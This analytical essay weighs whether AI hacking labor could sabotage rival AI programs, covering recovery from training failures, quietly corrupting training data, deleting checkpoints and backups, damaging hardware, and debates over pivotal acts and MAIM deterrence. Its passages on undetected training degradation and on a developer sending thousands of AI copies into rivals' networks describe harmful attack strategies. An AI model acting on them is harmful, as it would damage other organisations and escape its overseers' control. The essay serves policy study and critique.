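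The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, records how a training run recovered from failures. The first and main stage of training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and recovered from 103 failures, about one every five hours. It typically resumed within ten minutes but needed most of an hour to get back to nearly full speed. Work that counted toward the final model took up 77 percent of the time. During some of the rest, Reflection used the chips for something else.

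Failures waste a larger share of time on larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. With 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes and recovery took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. The researchers raised that to 80 percent by letting the unaffected groups of GPUs keep working while the failed group restarted.

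If a run works for an average time A between failures, and each failure costs it a time R, the share of time it spends working is

A / (A + R)

*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this form to estimate training efficiency. In Meta's case, A is eight minutes and R is ten, which gives the 44 percent.

A saboteur who could only crash a run would add to failures that engineers already deal with every day. If recovering from each crash took an hour, the saboteur would have to cause one after every hour of work to halve the run's progress, and the engineers would soon look for the reason. Newer methods shorten recovery further. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a method that keeps the current model in memory when the training program fails, so that a standby program can take over on the same chips. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes,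 this kept the cluster productive more than 95 percent of the time, which means each failure lost about half a minute.

Leto can recover quickly only if the hardware is still usable, and all these systems were designed to handle accidents, not attacks. An intruder who deleted the checkpoints, or controlled the software that assigns work to the chips, could prevent a restart until the company had cleaned its systems.

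### Spoiling the work unnoticed

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM, suggests that hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished AI performs poorly. This could set a rival back much further than a crash, because the rival loses all the work done since the damage began. If hackers start corrupting a run in its second week and engineers notice in the tenth, the rival has to go back eight weeks. It also has to find the cause, or the damage may recur.

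Meta's engineers have faced an accidental version of this problem, because faulty chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without crashing. On the 32,000-GPU job, these errors caused 37 interruptions, which the engineers traced to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had affected 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters.

Finding those 32 numbers was impressive, but they had jumped to enormous values, and a saboteur would choose a less obvious change. Meta also checks suspect machines by running the same training twice and comparing the results. This can expose a faulty chip, but not altered training data, since both runs would use the same altered data.

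As with the sabotage tool fast16, the attacker would need errors large enough to matter but small enough to escape notice. Developers test a model repeatedly while it trains, so they would probably notice a large drop in ability.

### Deleting models, data and code

A model's weights are valuable but take up little storage. Beam has 501 billion parameters, which at two bytes each come to about a terabyte, small enough for one ordinary hard drive. Reflection has also released Beam's weights publicly, so no attack on the company could erase every copy. A company that keeps its weights private has copies on the machines that serve customers, and it can keep another in a safe.

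Developers already have reasons to keep copies in several places. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves checkpoints in a machine's own memory, in the memory of other machines and in remote storage, so that progress can survive the failure of a whole cluster. But an intruder with administrator access might be able to delete the remote copies as well, so a copy that nobody can change or delete over the network is much safer.

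If a company lost every copy of a model but kept its data, code and chips, it could train the model again. Beam's main training run, the stage after it and the longest period of reinforcement learning took about eight weeks in all. The largest models may take longer, but retraining should be quicker than the original project because the staff would already know which methods work and could skip most of the experiments.

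Some data would be harder to replace. A company can download public web pages again, though it would have to clean them again too. It might not be able to recover records of how people used its products, or examples it had paid experts to write.

An attacker might also wipe the company's ordinary office computers. The best public evidence on how long that takes to repair comes from other industries. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost nearly all its Windows computers to NotPetya in 2017. Adam Banks, then its head of information security, described the recovery in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. Only eight of the 3,492 computers at the Copenhagen office still worked. Maersk took three months to get fully back online, and the damage and recovery together cost an estimated $700 million.

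Maersk had backups, but the index that listed them was on an infected server. It had also lost every copy of Active Directory, the system that controls who can log in to what, except one in Lagos, where a power cut had taken the local server offline before NotPetya reached it. A company jet collected that server's hard drive. Banks estimates that the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM helped 2,000 Maersk staff rebuild. If an attacker hit every AI developer at once, the developers would all compete for the same specialists. They might also lack the AI models that would otherwise do much of the rebuilding.

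Other organizations have recovered faster. In March 2026, hackers wiped laptops, phones and other devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. The group behind the attack claimed to have wiped 200,000 systems, according to Fierce Biotech's *Stryker continues to bring hacked systems back online after patients delay surgeries*. Stryker rebuilt from protected backups and announced three weeks after the attack that it had restored operations, according to FOX 17's *Stryker says operations fully restored after March cyberattack*. The attack hurt the company's first-quarter results but did not change its sales forecast for the year, according to MedTech Dive. At the University of Mississippi Medical Center, ransomware took systems offline for nine days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026*.

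These cases are only a rough guide. An AI developer could resume training before it had repaired every laptop, so its R might be shorter than Maersk's three months. But Maersk was not NotPetya's intended target, and the malware did not affect the company's Linux machines or central storage. An attacker who had studied an AI company would attack its backups and the machines that train its models, which might make R longer.

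### Damaging chips and buildings

Destroying hardware would delay a rival the longest, because the rival would have to buy scarce replacement chips and find somewhere to install them. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI data center capacity.

Drone damage to data centers can disrupt service for more than six months. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged another in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late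 October Amazon still had not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE.

Breaking equipment is much harder with software, because stopping a chip usually leaves it intact. An attacker generally has to misuse the systems that power or cool the equipment, and these often have separate protections against overheating and electrical faults.

Investigators cited in The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) said the December 2025 attacks on Poland's energy system had a purely destructive aim. The hackers damaged the firmware (built-in software) of controllers at substations serving wind and solar farms. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. The hackers also failed to cut off heat from a plant that serves almost half a million customers, despite stealing data from it since March.

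Hackers have done more physical harm by tampering with cooling systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in October and November 2026, they got into refrigeration controls at supermarkets across Europe and ruined food by raising the temperature to as much as 50°C. The first wave affected 700 sites in France. A data center also depends on cooling, but unlike food, its chips slow down or switch themselves off when they get too hot.

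Damaged firmware could still cause a long delay if technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs, four to a machine as in Reflection's racks, and each machine takes two hours to repair. The repairs would take 50,000 hours of work, or about a month for 200 technicians working eight hours a day. The two-hour figure is invented, and the work would go much faster if the company could repair the machines remotely.

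### Suppliers and staff

An attack on a chip factory would delay the rival's expansion but leave its existing chips running. The rival would fall behind by roughly as long as deliveries stopped, less any time it could cover with stock or other suppliers. The attack might also delay the attacker's own orders, since leading developers depend on many of the same factories.

How much a shortage slows a rival depends on what else the rival is short of. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how one country might try to degrade another's supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each takes a different amount of time to replace. If a country has plenty of chips but too little electricity, losing some of the chips might make little difference.

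Skilled workers take a long time to train, but hackers can't delete what they know. Hackers could destroy their notes and lock them out of their accounts, which might stop work for days or weeks. But the staff would still remember how they built their systems and which experiments failed, which would shorten almost every other kind of recovery. Some of that knowledge is also public. For example, Reflection's report on Beam includes much of its training method.

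### The dispute over sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can already sabotage frontier AI development. They say that the data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, that most labs have remarkably lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company needs to compete with its rivals.

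In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reply to the original MAIM paper, Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage is far from guaranteed to succeed. Cyberattacks alone may not completely prevent AI development, because a country can rebuild a damaged data center and move training to another one in the meantime. It could also spread the work over many sites or put the most important ones underground.

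Part of the disagreement is about which weapons the attacker has. The size of a data center matters a great deal to someone with missiles but much less to a hacker, and a state can block chip supplies with laws and ships as well as malicious software. Of the reasons Hendrycks and Khoja give, only lax security is mainly about hacking. They make a good case that a state willing to use all its means could cripple an AI program, but that doesn't show that a developer with only AI hackers could.

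The Amazon case supports both sides. The buildings have been out of service for more than seven months, but most customers had moved their work elsewhere before Amazon gave up on recovering the data. EnterpriseAM reports that the UAE is now considering whether to spread a planned AI campus across the country.

Moving a large training run is harder than moving a bank's website. Meta's 100,000-GPU design uses several nearby buildings joined by a single fast network, and few places have that much spare capacity. A run the size of Beam's, about 6,000 GPUs, would be much easier to move. Most AI chips are outside the leading labs, so a company with enough money could probably rent some replacements, but perhaps not enough in one place.

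Wildeford and Delaney's point that data centers can be rebuilt also gives little indication of how long that would take. If rebuilding takes nine months and the attacker needs only a six-month delay, the attack has worked.

### Attacking again and again

Each attack delays a program only temporarily, so an attacker who wants a longer delay has to keep attacking successfully. Experts disagree about how long even Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program.

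The formula for crashes also applies here, with weeks in place of minutes. R is how long a successful attack stops the program, and A is the average time the program then works before the next attack succeeds. If R is two weeks and A is four weeks, the program runs two-thirds of the time. To halve its progress, the attacker has to make A equal to R.

The table shows the share of time a program would keep working if each successful attack stopped it for two weeks, three weeks (as at Stryker), or three months (as at Maersk).

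| Working time between successful attacks | R = 2 weeks | R = 3 weeks | R = 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50% | 40% | 13% |
| 4 weeks | 67% | 57% | 24% |
| 13 weeks | 87% | 81% | 50% |
| 52 weeks | 96% | 95% | 80% |

If each successful attack cost a rival two weeks of progress, an attacker would need 13 successes a year to halve that rival's progress, or 65 a year to do the same to five rivals. If each success cost 13 weeks, two a year against each rival would be enough. If software could destroy hardware that took 30 weeks to replace, the attacker would need an average of less than one success a year against each rival.

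The formula implies that repeated attacks would add W × R / A months to a project that needs W months of work. A one-year project would take 18 months if A were four weeks and R were two, and 24 months if A and R were equal. This assumes that each attack stops all work, although researchers could still plan experiments and write code while their cluster was down.

It is doubtful that anyone could keep up that pace. In 2025, Russian hackers spent two months inside a Ukrainian grain company's network before wiping its data, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*. The hackers at the Polish heating plant had access for about nine months and still failed.

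More hackers can help because they can work on several attacks at once. To succeed every four weeks with intrusions that take nine weeks each, an attacker would need two or three in progress at any time, or nine if only one in four worked. Thousands of AI copies could easily run that many.

But recovery can ruin attacks still in preparation. Maersk rebuilt its infected systems from a clean version instead of trying to remove the malicious software. A company that does the same throughout its network may remove intruders it never detected. If the attacker then needs nine weeks to get back in, and each attack stops work for two weeks, the program runs 82 percent of the time. To halve the program's progress, the attacker would have to use AI labor to cut those nine weeks to two.

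Victims also learn from each attack. Toward the end of its main training run, Reflection installed fixes based on earlier failures, and the share of time spent on useful work rose from 73 to 92 percent. Those failures were accidents, whereas an attacker would try to get around the fixes. But the same engineers and tools would be available after an attack.

Suppose the first working period (A) lasts four weeks and the first recovery (R) takes two. If the victim learned nothing, it would lose 16 weeks in a year. If it learned enough from each attack to make the next working period 50% longer and the next recovery 25% shorter, it would lose only about five and a half weeks. These rates are invented, and an attacker that learned just as fast could cancel out the victim's gains.

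More labor can offset some of this learning but not all of it. Fixing a flaw makes A longer, but AI copies can shorten it again by finding another flaw. If the victim stores a copy of its models and code offline, R gets shorter however the next intruder gets in, and more hackers can't change that.

The victim's precautions also slow its own work. If a developer moved its work to isolated machines and required a second person to approve every important change, it might lose only 10 percent of its time to attacks. But if the new rules slowed everyone down by 20 percent, it would make 72 percent of its normal progress, and most of the loss would come from the precautions.

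## What the answer means for plans to stop rivals

Who could carry out an attack, and how soon, depends on whether attackers are limited mainly by labor, insight, or something else, such as access or time.

### If labor is enough

In this case, a developer with a modest lead could stop its rivals without relying on a superhuman mind. It would still have to trust the copies it sent into other people's networks. If each of 10,000 copies independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious unintended harm, such as shutting down a hospital that used the same cloud service as a target, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one such accident. But the copies share the same weights, so they might all behave well or all make the same mistake.

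The lead also has to last long enough. Let G be the time until the nearest rival has equally good AI hackers, P the time the attack takes to prepare, and R the time the rival needs to recover. If the attack comes before the rival catches up and stops its progress completely, the rival will have equally good hackers this long after the attack:

G − P + R

The table assumes that preparation takes three months, close to the 87 days in the earlier example.

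| Lead (G) | R = 2 weeks | R = 3 months | R = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Rival catches up first | Rival catches up first | Rival catches up first |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |

In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. An attack that delayed the rival by three months would extend that lead to nine months, six of which the leader already had. A pivotal act has to do more than postpone the problem, so the leader would have to use that time to achieve something lasting, or keep attacking. Once the rivals caught up, they would have equally good hackers and a reason to retaliate.

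Developers might also try to disable rival AI programs before being attacked themselves. If five developers were able to do this, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of trying in a given year, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would try that year.

### If it takes superhuman insight

Only an AI far above human level could supply the missing idea. That is the kind of AI whose alignment is most in doubt, and its makers would have great trouble checking a plan they couldn't have thought of themselves.

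If the developer did have good reason to trust such a system, it might not need to attack anyone, because it could ask the system to help secure the world's computers or work on alignment. This might not hold for a system that was brilliant only at hacking.

A comment on *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* attributes the idea of pivotal acts to the belief that AI will be able to carry one out long before anyone can build an AI trustworthy enough to manage an explosion of intelligence and industry. That gap is longest if ordinary hacking labor is enough to disable rival programs. The argument for a pivotal act is then stronger, but more developers could also attempt one.

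### If access, time and recovery matter most

A developer's short lead may run out before the attack is ready. If getting access takes eight months and the lead is six months, doubling the number of copies of the AI won't help, and a smarter model will help only if it finds a quicker way in. The developer could start before it had the advanced AI, but then it would need ordinary hackers and would risk discovery for longer.

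Governments would have an advantage in stopping rivals because their intelligence agencies have already done much of the waiting these operations require. A state might therefore be better able to do this than a company with a better model.

### The case against acting alone

Andrew Critch objects to the plan whether or not it would work. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he argues that merely intending to shut down everyone else's AI programs does harm years before anyone has an AI that could do it.

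A group that planned to stop its rivals would have to hire people who could tolerate a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other organizations wouldn't want to work with it. As the group grew, its members would start to distrust colleagues who seemed less committed. If it did build a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend against it, and might act rashly. People who left would tell others about the plan. Rival developers would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder and take more risks.

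A developer with thousands of AI hackers could do without most of the human recruits, which would make the plan easier to staff and keep secret. But fewer people would then be able to refuse to take part. And if human-level AI hackers are enough to disable rival programs, rivals have reason to fear such a developer well before it builds anything superhuman.

Critch agrees that humanity should have a way to shut down runaway AI, such as devices that disable hardware with electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it. They could instead show their systems' surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* makes a similar argument about a worldwide network of such devices. If one institution imposed the network, that would be a pivotal act, but Critch would prefer that several states and companies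 build it together.

Several readers replied that people who favor pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading anyone else. One wrote in the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another gave the example of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments hadn't banned it, even though its danger is much easier to understand than AI's.

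That reader thought a single developer was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than the world's major governments acting together, even allowing for the problems Critch describes. Critch answered that the act can't be separated from the years of fear and mistrust that lead up to it. Someone else asked what the developer would do next, since every government would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. To hold them off, the developer would need an AI that could defeat armies.

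Nobody in the thread measured either side's chances. But each additional rival lowers the odds of stopping them all, so acting alone may be harder than its supporters assumed.

A reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raises the separate concern that treating whole strategies as villainous and unmentionable makes people less honest about what they think. This is a reason to discuss pivotal acts openly, but it doesn't justify carrying one out.

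### Whether the winner would take its time

A developer that stopped every rival might still not use the time it gained. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024), Cederborg argues that pressure to hurry can also come from inside the winning group.

In Cederborg's scenario, people find a way to make themselves more intelligent and improve the method with each generation. They build a limited AI that copies their minds onto computers and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. They then have unlimited time to decide what goals to give a far more powerful AI. But the newest generation discovers that its enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude it, so it has a reason to push for launching the powerful AI at once, before anyone has checked the goals properly. Because the newest generation is the most capable, it may well persuade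 the rest.

The scenario is far-fetched, partly because Cederborg assumes away most other problems to isolate this one. In a second example, which is closer to ordinary politics, the launch needs a two-thirds vote and the majority that favors one design is shrinking. If its support is at 75 percent and falls by two points a year, it has about four years to approve the launch. A company's leaders could be in the same position if they expected a new board or government to replace them.

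Hurrying would be dangerous because a bad goal can look fine for a long time. Cederborg points to a published proposal for basing an AI's goals on the wishes of all humanity. Nobody noticed for years that it gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

### Crimes and possible acts of war

A developer that broke into its competitors' systems and destroyed their data would be committing crimes in most countries. In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It exempts lawfully authorized intelligence work by government agencies, but it does not exempt a company because it believes it is preventing a catastrophe.

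A foreign government might also treat the attack as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If an American company disabled a Chinese program, Chinese leaders might suspect that the US government was involved.

### Sabotage as deterrence between states

Under MAIM, governments would do the sabotage, and ideally the threat of it would make attacks unnecessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the idea that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. China, for example, would rather risk a war than let the United States become dominant, and the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. If both governments understand this, neither tries to dominate.

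*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the claim that states will behave this way by default from the claim that they should try to make the arrangement more stable. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the result is terrible.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the proposed ladder of responses. It starts with covert sabotage, then escalates to open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down.

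MAIM assumes that sabotage is relatively easy. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the people who proposed MAIM, calls for expanding the United States' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some sabotage may in fact be easy. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) cites research finding that the number of corrupted samples needed to spoil a language model stays nearly constant as its training data grows.

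Cyberattacks matter because they are the step on the escalation ladder that a government can take without obviously starting a war. If AI labor makes hacking reliable, states could enforce their demands through covert sabotage. If hacking delays a program by only a few weeks, a state determined to stop its rival will have to escalate to missile strikes.

### Objections to MAIM

A nuclear launch is easy to recognize, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which small step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation by itself. Abecassis worries that this line comes too late, because such a fleet might produce superintelligence before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years to react.

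They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. Nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what the response would be. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a lab could automate its research a little at a time.

A state also has to know what its rival is doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that counting chips and data centers can miss better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Progress can also come suddenly and at many separate labs, and the spying needed to track it could provoke a conflict.

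Attacking a harmless project could be disastrous, and so could failing to stop a real bid for dominance. If one in 20 suspicious projects were a real bid, and spies flagged 90 percent of the real ones but also 10 percent of the harmless ones, only about a third of their warnings would be right. A government that attacked after every warning would usually be attacking a harmless project, but if it waited for certainty, it might be too late to stop a real bid.

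Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a project it can't see, so it can't use that threat to demand inspections. It could threaten something else, but that would escalate the dispute.

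Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would sabotage an American project if the response might be nuclear. At RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warn that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja would instead apply those words to the rival's bid for dominance. They see sabotage as self-defense and expect governments to accept it as they realize what is at stake. They may be right that the bid for dominance is the first act of aggression, but war could still follow if the other side disagreed.

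**Whether the threat would deter anyone.** The RAND researchers also observe that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as a state whose program is sabotaged. It might as well keep going and hope. Let V be the value of winning the race, q the chance that sabotage stops the program, and C any further harm the saboteur inflicts. Compared with giving up, racing is worth

(1 − q) × V − q × C

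If C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, C has to be more than 11 percent of V to make racing a bad choice. If it works half the time, C has to be greater than V, and when V is the value of world dominance, a punishment that severe seems close to war.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. He expects sabotage to delay programs rather than stop them, and reports that in the war games he has seen, both sides sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly. He would prefer red lines that come earlier and are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centers. These limits would delay some of the benefits of AI.

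Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is useful even against a rival that won't stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than deterrence, because the threat would slow a determined rival and warn everyone else but might not prevent superintelligence.

### What cheap hacking labor would change

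Most discussion of MAIM is about the United States and China. If AI can supply most of the skill needed for sabotage, many more governments could threaten it. If each capable state had a 5 percent chance of sabotaging someone's AI program in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 14 percent with three such states and 64 percent with 20.

The countries with the least to lose might be the most willing to sabotage rival AI programs. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Iran has already threatened physical attacks. According to Help Net Security, about a month after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other US companies as possible targets. It then threatened a $30 billion AI data center in the United Arab Emirates, but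 didn't carry out the threat.

A longer list of suspects also makes it harder to work out who was responsible. Suppose the evidence fits the real attacker ten times better than it fits any other suspect. If all the suspects were equally likely beforehand, investigators could be 83 percent sure with three suspects but only 34 percent sure with 20. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. If that made the evidence fit the real attacker only twice as well as any other suspect, confidence would fall to 50 percent with three suspects and 10 percent with 20.

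Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since sabotage stops a program no matter who carries it out. But they also want states to use small attacks to show growing alarm, and the victim of an anonymous attack wouldn't know whose demands to meet. The attacker could privately claim responsibility, but so could an uninvolved state. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country.

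Cheap hacking also makes it riskier to leave AI programs vulnerable. MAIM's supporters don't want states to protect their programs so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. But if criminals can hire thousands of AI hackers, companies will need strong defenses to stay in business, and those defenses will hinder foreign governments too. A rival would have trouble telling whether the defenses were meant for criminals or for governments.

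### Proposals from 2026

Analysts in Washington now openly discuss sabotaging foreign AI. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which the former national security official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that missiles and bombs would be the last and most dangerous option.

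The headline is stronger than Stokes's own argument. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, diplomatic channels to China, and preparations to copy or steal AGI technology. CNAS also questions MAIM's starting point, because a state with AGI would still have to find ways to turn it into wealth and power, and some of those ways might not work.

Members of two US House committees have already rehearsed part of such a conflict. In an exercise described in *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, they played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

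Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would rather make sabotage less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making US AI resilient enough to ride out a crisis, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy during the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides. Resilience would be most useful if hacking labor is cheap, because offline copies and quick repairs work against any attacker, including one that nobody can identify. But it would also protect a program bidding for dominance.

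Restraint requires some trust that the other side will slow down too. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Kluth) compares the AI race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
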